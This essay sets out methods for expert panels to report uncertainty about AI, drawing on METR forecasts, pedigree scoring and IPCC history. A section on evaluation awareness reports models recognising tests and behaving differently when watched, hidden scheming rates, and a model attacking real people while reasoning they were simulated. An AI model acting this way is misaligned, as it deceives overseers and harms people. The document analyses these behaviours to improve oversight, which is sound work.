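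An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. METR thinks its time estimates for most of its longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. If a true tenfold increase in task length is measured as twelvefold, the trend line is too steep by a factor of log 12 / log 10, or 1.08, and a measured doubling time of 131 days should be 141. The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

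The individual horizons are much less reliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March thought this was much too conservative. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 12-hour estimate fell to about seven hours, almost entirely because of a few optimisation problems on which the model did very well. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

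The choice of starting year affects the result far more than any other choice, and it is a judgment, not a measurement. From a 12-hour horizon, a doubling time of 196 days gives 44 hours after a year, 131 days gives 83 hours, and 89 days gives 206 hours. Fitting one line from 2019 assumes that a single steady process has been at work all along, while starting in 2024 assumes that something changed and that the change will last.

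The matrix for assumptions fits this choice better than the matrix for numbers. Take the assumption that progress since 2019 has been one steady exponential. As an illustration, it might get 1 for plausibility, 1 for agreement among peers, 0 for alternatives, since there are many, and 0 for influence, since it largely determines the result. Van der Sluijs and colleagues would call this a weak link. It might also get 1 for the analyst's views and interests, since people who already worry about rapid progress have a reason to prefer the later start, and people who think the worry is overblown have a reason to prefer the earlier one.

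### Objections to the scores

The scores are only ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 1 is better than a 0, but nobody has shown that the two steps are the same size. Averaging the scores assumes they are, so an input with scores of 4, 4, 0 and 0 gets the same strength as one with four 2s. Other values for the five levels could keep them in the same order but change this result. With values of 0, 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the second input would come out far ahead, and with 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 4, the first would.

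The usual defence is that the strength is used only to sort the inputs, so that analysts know which to look at first. This works when the differences are large, as between paint sales at 0.8 and solvent content at 0.3, but it does not justify ranking an input at 0.53 above one at 0.50. Van der Sluijs and colleagues also use a kite diagram, which avoids averaging by giving each criterion its own axis, so a 0 for validation remains visible however good the other scores are.

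Scorers disagree. For METR's doubling time, a generous scorer might give 3 on every criterion, for an overall score of 0.75, and a strict one might give 1, 2, 2 and 1, for 0.38. In a kite diagram, the lowest score on each criterion marks the edge of a green area and the highest marks the edge of an amber one, so a wide amber band means that the experts disagree. One very harsh scorer can make the green area much smaller, in which case the researchers draw a second, lighter green area that excludes that person's scores. Their experts discussed the scores as a group and then wrote them down individually. The researchers deliberately did not ask for a consensus, because they regard the disagreement as part of the uncertainty.

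That may be the most useful habit for an AI panel to copy. Each of the UN panel's 40 members could score the doubling time on a card in a few minutes, and the panel could publish the spread of scores without anyone having to dissent in public.

A strength of 0.53 also looks like a measurement, although the digits came from somebody's opinion of four short phrases. The complaint about false precision in *Quality in environmental science for policy* applies here. The paper also argues that criteria about scientific content are not enough, and that the quality of knowledge for policy depends on the political and social setting in which people produce and use it. None of the four criteria in the paint matrix covers that setting. The assumption matrix covers some of it, in the rows on stakeholders, resources and the analyst's interests.

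Printing the words in place of the numbers would help. "No independent check; most long tasks never timed on people" is still short, and an official can't average it with anything as they could "0.53". The Dutch environmental assessment agency, now called PBL, seems to have had this sort of use in mind. It describes the goal of NUSAP as disciplining and structuring the critical appraisal of the knowledge behind a figure. In 2003 it adopted guidance on uncertainty that includes NUSAP in a catalogue of tools. In *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions*, van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues (2008) describe that guidance as an aid to reflection, not a protocol. Five years after its adoption, not every project at the agency fully used the guidance, but they thought the agency's reports had become better at communicating uncertainty.

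### Rival models with the same pedigree

Pedigree scoring can show when a dispute is about the structure of a model. The 2008 paper applied the Dutch guidance to the health effects of fine particles in the air. It sorted the uncertainties in a table by where they arose, such as in the data or the model structure, and by whether statistics could describe them. It classed most of the problems with model structure as recognised ignorance and scenario uncertainty, and very few as statistical uncertainty. It also marked separately which parts rested on weak knowledge and which on value-laden choices. A reader of such a table can see that the argument is over the model and that more measurements of air quality might not settle it.

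Pedigree scores are less help in choosing between models. The three curves for the messaging service all came from the same user counts, so they would get identical scores for empirical basis and validation. The same problem arises with AI progress. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR sees no sign of the slowdown that a levelling-off curve would need, and notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

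The diagram also misses factors that the model leaves out, because its vertical axis comes from varying the inputs of that one model. A model of steady doubling has no input for how much AI speeds up its own development. That factor therefore has no influence on the model's result and never appears on the diagram, however much it matters in the world. An analyst can find it only by scoring the assumption that left it out.

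A low strength doesn't make a model wrong, either. Knowledge about a new process usually starts with guessed numbers and nothing to check them against, while a model of the familiar past can have excellent data and leave out what is about to change. A panel that simply preferred the model with the better pedigree would lean towards whatever people have been measuring longest.

The scores are more useful for deciding what to find out next. Paying people to attempt the long tasks would make time horizons more trustworthy. It would do little to settle whether progress will feed on itself, because that dispute depends on the weakest part of the argument, which is how much AI boosts AI research. METR's November study of research at Anthropic tried to estimate this boost directly.

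## Ways of reporting ignorance

Pedigree scores grade an existing number, but on some questions experts have no number they would defend. They may know only that a quantity will rise, or that nobody can tell, and the panel needs a way to report that.

### A ladder from probability to ignorance

*Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) ranks the possible statements about uncertainty from most to least precise. Assessors start with the most precise kind and move down the ranking until they reach one they can justify in writing.

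| Level | What assessors state | When they step down | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probability distribution | How probable each value is | They cannot defend the shape of the curve | The error in a model's score on a large fixed test |
| Bounds | The 5th and 95th percentiles | They are not confident that the bounds are about right | The doubling time of task length since 2019 |
| First-order estimate | The value to within a factor of two or ten | Other reasonable assumptions would change the order of magnitude | The longest programming task a given model can manage |
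| Expected sign or trend | Up, down or no change | The arguments for the opposite are about as good | Whether agents will manage longer tasks in 2030 than today |
| Ambiguous sign or trend | The arguments on both sides | The arguments are too weak to be plausible | Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more |
| Effective ignorance | That they do not know, and what is wrong with such guesses as they have | | How millions of conversations with AI together change a society |

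*Levels adapted from Kandlikar and colleagues. The AI examples are illustrations.*

Kandlikar and colleagues want the true value to fall outside the stated bounds about one time in ten, and not much less often, which rules out widening the range to be safe. The two lowest levels, ambiguity and effective ignorance, differ in how good the arguments are. A coin toss would count as ambiguous, because people understand coins very well but still cannot predict the result. Effective ignorance applies when nobody can give a decent reason for expecting either result.

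Kandlikar and colleagues' main example is a chart in the IPCC's 2001 report that showed how strongly various substances warm or cool the planet. The IPCC gave ranges for the substances, warned that the ranges had no statistical basis, and rated scientific understanding of three quarters of the substances "very low". Kandlikar and colleagues would give a full probability distribution for greenhouse gases. For sulphate particles, they would give bounds if the assessors could defend them, and otherwise only the expected sign, since there are good reasons to think that sulphates cool the planet. The range for mineral dust ran from cooling to warming, so they would drop the range and present the arguments for each.

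For the messaging service, a panel could move down the ladder as the forecast date gets further away. For year 8, the rival models gave 204,000 and 344,000 users, close enough for the panel to report bounds. For year 9, they gave 339,000 and just over a million, which supports a first-order estimate at best. For year 10, one model gave no finite value, and the panel could say only that the service would have more users than today. If a survey then showed that users leave in groups, even that growth would be in doubt.

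The IPCC guidance has a similar scale, for which Mastrandrea and colleagues cite the 2005 paper. It runs in the opposite direction, from A, the least precise, to F, a full distribution. They merged the two lowest levels, so A covers both a variable that could go either way and a process that scientists barely understand, and authors give neither a confidence level. For AI, this merger hides a useful distinction. There are good arguments on both sides about whether AI favors attackers or defenders, and a reader who knows them can watch for developments that would tip the balance. AI's effect on a whole society is so poorly understood that a reader has much less to watch for.

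Refusing to grade a finding can also keep it out of an assessment's main conclusions. *Uncertainty* points out that the IPCC expects its "key findings" to carry a term from its scales, so knowledge that does not fit the scales tends not to count as key. The UN's AI panel avoided this by listing areas of ignorance among its main conclusions.

Kandlikar and colleagues expected critics to complain that the ladder treats findings differently and makes them hard to compare. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, raises the more serious objection that people often invoke deep uncertainty to prevent quantification, and then cannot carry the uncertainty through a chain of reasoning. If a disaster requires three events and the panel writes "ambiguous" for one of them, nobody can calculate the chance of the disaster. Kandlikar and colleagues would answer that a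 made-up figure for that event adds information that does not exist. This reply is good when experts would refuse to bet at any odds, but weak when they have odds in mind and would rather not publish them.

Panels have a motive to be vague. Kandlikar and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Michael Smithson and others in which people found vague sources that agreed more credible than precise sources that disagreed. A panel may therefore gain trust by moving down the ladder to a statement all its members can sign, even when most of them could defend a more precise one. The written justification at each step is the main protection against this.

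### The ice that the 2007 range left out

The West Antarctic Ice Sheet contains enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. In 2001 the IPCC expected it to remain stable until 2100, and gave a very uncertain upper limit on how fast it might break up after that. While the next report was being written, parts of the ice sheet began to flow faster. In 2002 much of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, collapsed within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The models of the time could not reproduce these changes.

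In its next report, the IPCC (2007) projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099, across six emissions scenarios. The range came from the spread of model results, and the IPCC said it could not assess the range's likelihood as it had done for temperature. It assumed that the extra ice loss already under way from faster ice flow, which was raising the sea by about 0.3 millimetres a year, would continue unchanged. This adds 3.5 centimetres in 110 years.

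The chapter also gave results for two alternatives. If the faster flow was a temporary adjustment, the rise would be 2 centimetres smaller. If it grew in proportion to global warming, the upper bounds would increase by 10 to 20 centimetres, raising the highest from 0.59 to 0.76 metres. The authors could not assess the likelihood of any of the three assumptions, but the headline range used only one.

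The new sea-level range was narrower at both ends than the 2001 range, largely because the authors had changed how they treated the uncertainties. Someone comparing the two reports would think that scientists had become more certain about sea level, when they had lost confidence in their ice models over the same period. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes the report's warning that "larger values cannot be excluded".

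Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the drive for agreement draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then fix on the published number and forget the extremes it leaves out. They wrote that caveats in the chapters often become cryptic in the summaries or disappear. They also thought assessment authors had alternatives to the models, such as extrapolating from past observations or asking experts for their probabilities.

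Their precedent was ozone depletion. From 1974, scientists projected the loss of the ozone layer using models of reactions between gases. Most researchers had discounted certain other reactions, and assessments gave little weight to the few who worried about them. In 1985, researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and the neglected reactions turned out to be the cause.

Pressure to agree does not seem to have caused the omission of the ice. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved, none of whom mentioned such pressure. According to extracts published by the climate scientist Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, the main cause was the new data, which new writing teams and a new chapter structure made harder to handle. O'Reilly and colleagues thought the IPCC authors may have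 been right not to force an agreement. But when other IPCC teams could not agree, as on climate sensitivity, they had printed a full range of rival results. A rule that a panel prints only what it agrees on can leave out the worst cases even if nobody is pressured to agree.

*Science*, which had published the criticism by Oppenheimer and colleagues, also published letters disputing it. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) accused them of several misleading statements. *Clarity on uncertainty* argued that the IPCC's credibility depends on agreement among so many scientists, and could suffer if the ranges included highly tentative processes. This argument supports leaving a poorly understood process out of the main range more strongly than it supports giving no figure for that process alongside the range.

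In 2021 the IPCC projected with medium confidence that, under very high emissions, sea level would likely be 0.63 to 1.01 metres higher by 2100 than in 1995–2014. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. It gave these higher figures low confidence and attached a storyline describing what would have to happen to reach them. Ice shelves would break up early, the Antarctic ice behind them would become unstable over wide areas, and Greenland would lose ice faster than projected.

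An engineer planning a flood barrier can design for a sea-level rise of 2 metres but not for "larger values", though she still has no probability for that rise. The IPCC classed the outcome as "low-likelihood, high-impact". Its glossary applies that term to outcomes whose probability is either low or not well known, but most readers will take it to mean "low". If an AI panel used the same label for loss of control, many readers would conclude that the risk is small, when the panel meant only that it could not estimate the probability.

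### Whether panels lean towards understatement

The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) blamed scientific "reticence" for weak warnings about the ice sheets. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues made the more general claim that scientists err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a less dramatic one, and fear of attack from sceptics may make them more cautious still.

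Their evidence comes from comparing old projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than in any of the models used for the 2007 report. No IPCC projection up to then had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the air.

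Some evidence points the other way, including some from the same paper. Brysse and colleagues report that the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. found the IPCC's first report had projected too much warming and sea-level rise. For the three later reports taken together, temperatures matched the projections. On hurricanes, the IPCC was slightly more forceful than a separate group of ten experts. The cases are also few and not independent. Two of the reviews that found underestimates used much the same data, and Oppenheimer, who had criticised the 2007 report, is one of the four people making the general claim. The record supports a tendency to understate changes in ice and sea level better than it supports a general rule that panels understate.

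Whether AI panels lean the same way probably depends on the subject. Their statements about what AI cannot do have mostly underestimated later systems, which fits the pattern. Forecasts of harm have no comparable record, and the incentives differ, since an AI company may gain from a reputation for building powerful systems. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to be aware that they can word a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed dangers, and this advice would suit both cases. A panel could tell readers which error it tried harder to avoid.

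### What "could not exclude" tells a reader

In 2025, several AI developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, before it had determined whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for concern.

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, it is applying a rule that requires safeguards unless it can show that the ability is absent. This rule is reasonable when the possible harm is catastrophic. But the phrase is consistent with a chance of one in a million or one in two. Once a panel copies it into a list of findings, readers may not know about the rule and will supply their own probability.

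What the phrase is worth depends on the test. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability. Let s be the chance that the test reveals the ability if it is there, and f the chance of a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Take p as 20 percent and f as 5 percent.

| What happened | Chance that the test reveals the ability | Probability that the model has it |
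|---|---|---|
| Tested and found absent | 95% | 1.3% |
| Tested with a weak test, which found nothing | 30% | 16% |
| Not tested | | 20% |

*Invented figures.*

A spokesperson could truthfully say "we have no evidence that the model has this ability" in all three cases. People learn little more from a weak test that finds nothing than from no test at all. If the weak test does find something, the probability that the model has the ability rises to 60 percent, because false alarms are rare. "We could not exclude it" might describe that situation too.

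A small trial in which every participant fails can still be consistent with a substantial success rate. Suppose ten novices attempt a harmless practice task with a model's help, and all ten fail. If the true success rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 26 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the trial therefore rules out only success rates above about 26 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent would require about 300 novices, all of whom fail.

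A panel can avoid most of the confusion by stating which of the three situations applies and how small an effect the test could have detected. For example, it could replace "could not exclude" with "Ten people tried and none succeeded, but the trial would probably have missed a success rate of one in twenty." The longer wording helps a minister see whether a bigger trial is worth paying for.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

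A strong test can become weak if the model recognises it as a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Evaluation Differential* that the term need not imply awareness in any philosophical sense. It requires only that signs of a test change what the model does.

Models are now good at spotting those signs. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI sessions came from tests or real use. The four open models rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session 78 to 81 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that, in the institute's tests of models before release, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems appear to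 be weakening.

There is experimental evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, on covert behaviour such as hiding actions from users. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being in a test.

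We can use the same method as before to calculate how much weaker the evidence from a clean result is when a model may recognise the test. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a tendency to misbehave. Suppose also that the test reveals this tendency nine times in ten if the model does not recognise the test, never reveals it if the model does, and gives no false alarms. If the model never recognises the test, a clean result cuts the probability from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If the model recognises the test 95 percent of the time, a clean result cuts it only to about 19 percent.

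Real models are probably somewhere in between. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked a belief that it was being tested to some concrete choice. Using 43 percent in the example above gives a probability of 11. But the choice need not have concerned misbehaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed what the model did. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the clean results justify a probability of 2 or 19.

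Vishwarupe and colleagues define the missing quantity, which they call the evaluation differential, as

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour under test conditions and P_D the rate in conditions like ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and the developer wants to claim that it schemes in no more than 10 percent of real uses. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20, and the real rate is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25 percent. The test appears to support the claim, and the claim is false.

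They also prove that averaging more results cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in test-like settings. For example, if half of the settings are test-like, a model that always shows a behaviour in those settings and never in ordinary ones scores 50 percent, and so does a model that shows it half the time in both. Only comparing results from the two kinds of setting distinguishes the models.

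That comparison is hardest to make for the worst risks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that it may be unavoidable that models recognise some tests, because many of the dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model, a judgement of whether it behaves as intended, because the model so often said it suspected a test. By declining, the evaluator reported its ignorance, which was more useful than giving the model a clean score would have been.

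When a model may suspect it is being tested, its bad results remain much stronger evidence than its good ones. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated reruns of the situation, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A panel could follow the same rule by counting misbehaviour in full, and could discount good behaviour according to the model's record of recognising tests.

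### Unknown unknowns

A panel can measure a recognition rate, but it can allow only in general terms for outcomes that nobody has thought of. One method is to reserve a probability ε for "something else" and multiply the probability of every listed outcome by 1 − ε. The listed outcomes stay in the same order of probability.

Reserving a probability ε for possibilities a panel has not listed makes a large difference to estimates of rare disasters, because some of those possibilities may lead to the same disaster. If the panel's model gives a disaster a probability p, the true figure could lie anywhere from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε. With p at 5 percent and ε at 10 percent, the range is 4.5 to 14.5 percent. Most of the upper figure comes from the reserve, so it depends largely on the value chosen for ε.

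The probability of a catch-all category is hard to choose well. Kandlikar and colleagues cite experiments in which people set it too low. For example, someone listing reasons a car will not start thinks of the battery and the fuel, and gives too little probability to everything else.

Where there is a record of past events, the Good–Turing rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a less arbitrary estimate of the probability that the next event will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a database held 200 AI incidents, and 12 kinds of incident appeared in it only once, the chance that the next incident would be of a new kind would be about 6 percent. The estimate depends on how finely people sort the incidents, and it assumes that the future resembles the record. It doesn't measure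 how bad the new kind would be.

The other method is a surprise list, in which the panel names things it does not expect but that would upset its conclusions. Strictly, anything on the list is no longer an unknown unknown, but the method can still catch a great deal because many famous surprises were not complete surprises. A few scientists already worried about the reactions that turned out to cause the ozone hole, and the IPCC knew that its range left out faster ice flow. With a list, the panel can include such worries in the summary before anybody agrees on them.

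Critics can fairly call the lists arbitrary too, since their contents depend on who is on the panel. Their length also matters. Kandlikar and colleagues report a finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler that people judge an event more probable when it is broken down into separate cases. Two panels that know equally little could therefore leave very different impressions if one writes "an accident" and the other describes six kinds of accident.

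Both methods would become less arbitrary if each new report began by comparing the major events since the last one with the previous list. The AI panels could do this regularly, since they report at least once a year. If three of the ten most important events had appeared on no list and in no forecast, the panel would have some basis for a reserve, and readers could judge how useful its surprise lists had been.

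## When experts hold different models: averaging, ranges and maps of disagreement

Members of a panel often have probabilities in mind, but these can differ widely because the members believe in different models. The panel can combine the probabilities into one, give a range that covers them, or report each view separately. Whichever it chooses, it first has to find out what its members think.

### Asking experts for numbers

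Expert elicitation is a structured interview that helps an expert express a judgement as probabilities. Interviewers usually start with the extremes, because people who name a best guess first tend to stay too close to it. They ask how high a quantity could go, then ask the expert to imagine it went higher and explain how. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating such interviews as a cheap alternative to doing the research.

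In 1995 Morgan and David Keith published interviews in which they asked 16 leading American climate scientists for, among other things, a probability distribution for climate sensitivity. If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by a little over 1°C. Most of the scientists expected more because they thought other effects, such as extra water vapour in the air, would amplify the warming. One was quite sure it would be only a few tenths of a degree, which would require the climate to damp the warming. Because he disagreed with the others about how the climate responds, better measurements of the quantities in the majority's models would not have settled the matter.

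Suppose, in round figures, that the dissenter said 0.3°C and the other fifteen all said 3°C. The average over the sixteen people is 2.8°C, which gives no sign that one of them held a different theory. The average over the two theories is 1.65°C, which neither side believes. Weighting theories by their number of supporters is a poor method, because that number depends on whom the interviewers invited as well as on the evidence. Weighting theories equally is no better, because anybody can change the average by proposing another theory.

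According to a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP, 2008), interviewing experts separately can bring out the full range of their judgements, whereas group discussion may inhibit those with extreme views. The IPCC's advice to write down estimates before any discussion serves the same purpose.

Some experts may not have a single probability to give. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for red in the second urn explains this, because both red and black would have to be less than 50 percent likely. For *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) offered climate scientists similar choices about climate sensitivity. A noticeable share chose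 in ways that no single set of probabilities could explain. The same is probably true of a larger share of AI experts, since the evidence on AI is thinner, but they will still give a single figure if an interviewer insists on one.

### One event, two models

Suppose a lake lies above a mountain village, behind a natural dam covered in gravel. Some geologists think there is ice under the gravel and put the chance that the dam will burst within ten years at 90 percent. Others think there is solid rock and put it at 2 percent. Call these models A and B. A panel that gives them equal weight reports

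0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46.

On the IPCC's scale, 46 percent is "about as likely as not", and none of the geologists believes it.

A hydrologist can test the water that seeps out below the dam. Near-freezing water is 90 percent probable under model A and 10 percent probable under model B. If the water is near freezing, the weight of model A rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

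and the pooled chance of a flood becomes 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 81 percent. If the water is warmer, the weights swap and the chance falls to about 11 percent. The calculation assumes that the temperature is a clue only to what the dam is made of.

In a second village, all the geologists agree that the dam is loose rubble and that about 46 percent of such dams burst within ten years. Their panel also reports 46 percent, but measuring the water temperature would not change that estimate. A mayor who sees only the figure can't tell whether her geologists agree or whether a temperature reading could change their estimate.

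The difference affects how much a water test is worth. Suppose moving the village costs 30 million and a flood would cost 100 million. At a 46 percent chance of a flood, the expected loss from staying is 46 million, so the mayor should move the village. If she tests the water first, she moves it only when the water is near freezing, which happens half the time. Otherwise she stays and accepts an expected loss of 10.8 million. Her average cost is then 20.4 million, so the test is worth up to 9.6 million in the first village and nothing in the second.

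Even the pooled figure depends on the method. Instead of averaging probabilities, a panel can take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. The odds under the two models are 9 and about 0.02, and their geometric mean is 0.43, which is a probability of 30 percent, or "unlikely" in the IPCC's terminology.

### Three ways to report the disagreement

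| Report | Before the test | Water near freezing | Water warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 46% | 81% | 11% |
| Range over both models | 2–90% | 2–90% | 2–90% |
| Range, with a weight of 20–80% on model A | 20–72% | 63–88% | 4–29% |
| Separate reports | A 90%, B 2% | A 90%, B 2%; the test favours A nine to one | A 90%, B 2%; the test favours B nine to one |

Pooling is most justified when experts share a model and differ through independent errors. Those errors partly cancel, so the average usually beats most of the individuals. It also gives an official a single number for a cost calculation. But averaging fails to combine the separate information each expert has. In the earlier example, five independent experts, each right 70 percent of the time, together justified almost 99 percent confidence, but their average would still be 70 percent.

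Pooling also needs weights, and the weights have to be justified. Roger Cooke developed a method that sets them by testing the experts on questions whose answers the organiser knows. This works if skill on the test questions carries over to the real one, which is hard to check when the real question is about something that has never happened.

A range needs no weights, and it shows that the experts disagree widely. Such ranges, called imprecise probabilities, also suit the scientists who could not settle on a single figure. But 2 to 90 percent runs from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a mayor who plans for the upper end will move the village whatever the hydrologist finds. As the table shows, the range stays the same after the test because each model still gives the same probability. The range changes with evidence only if the panel also limits the weights, as in the table's third row,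 and then the members must agree on the limits. The nested sets of probabilities proposed for the IPCC have the same problem.

Separate reports give readers everything they need to do the calculation, provided the panel also states what early signs each model implies, so that governments know what to watch for. But readers who know less than the panel must then weigh the models themselves, and a minister can quote only the view that suits the budget. Separate reports can also make a lone dissenter appear to represent half the profession. Stating how many members hold each view would help, but as with the 16 climate scientists, that number is not the probability that the view is right.

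A panel could publish the separate reports, the members' weights and the resulting average. This takes more space than a single term from a scale, but readers cannot recover the reports and weights from the average alone.

### What AI experts disagree about

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree about AI risk. Its paper *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes weeks of discussion among 22 people. The concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

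The average of the two medians is 10 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7 percent, so the choice of formula changes the answer by a factor of six. The participants also looked for questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. The geologists' test of the water, by contrast, would settle most of the geologists' dispute. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' forecast was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Much of the dispute between these two groups was therefore about how soon things would go wrong and how badly, which an average of the forecasts for 2100 would not show.

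The institute has since moved to larger, repeated surveys. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report the first three rounds of a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. They measured how much of the spread in the answers came from people's uncertainty about their own forecasts and how much from disagreement between them. The calculation uses a standard rule:

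total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

In the lake example, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0, the total variance is 0.248. The models' own uncertainty contributes 0.055 and the difference between them 0.194. Disagreement therefore makes up 78 percent of the variance, compared with none in the second village and 51 percent across the AI survey's questions. A panel could print this percentage beside any average to show readers how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

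*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which the United Nations panel cites, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The survey took about eight hours to complete and ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast growth, employment and inequality both without assuming a scenario and under each one.

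On average, the economists assigned a probability of 39 percent to the slow scenario, 47 percent to the moderate one and 14 percent to the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, yet the median economist expected growth of only 3.3 percent a year up to 2030 under that scenario, compared with 2.5 percent overall. The researchers then split the variance in the economists' forecasts into four parts.

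| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

*Figures from Karger and colleagues.*

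The United Nations panel's footnote correctly says that the vast majority of expert disagreement lies within scenarios. For growth in 2030, 16.1 of the 16.4 points of disagreement do. But readers may miss that disagreement, both within and between scenarios, is a small part of the total uncertainty. The typical economist's uncertainty about their own forecast was much larger than the differences between economists. For the labour force in 2050, disagreement makes up about 40 percent of the total, so a single average would lose far more information.

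The split is less clean than the table suggests, because the researchers had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Disagreement about which of those two will happen therefore counts as disagreement within a scenario. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability anywhere from 17 to 60 percent, but the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. A rough calculation suggests that this disagreement accounts for about 2 percent of the total variance, too little to overturn the result. Each scenario also combines office work with robotics, so two economists who both imagined rapid progress may have pictured different machines. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because the written explanations were similar.

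Who answered the survey matters more. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 completed it, about 3 percent. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that people disagree about the future of AI rather than about the economics. His conclusion and the survey's finding could both be right, since Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may lack people with the most extreme expectations of AI. In the institute's monthly panel, respondents in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but made much the same economic forecasts. This fits the view that expecting faster AI progress does not by itself change an economist's forecast.

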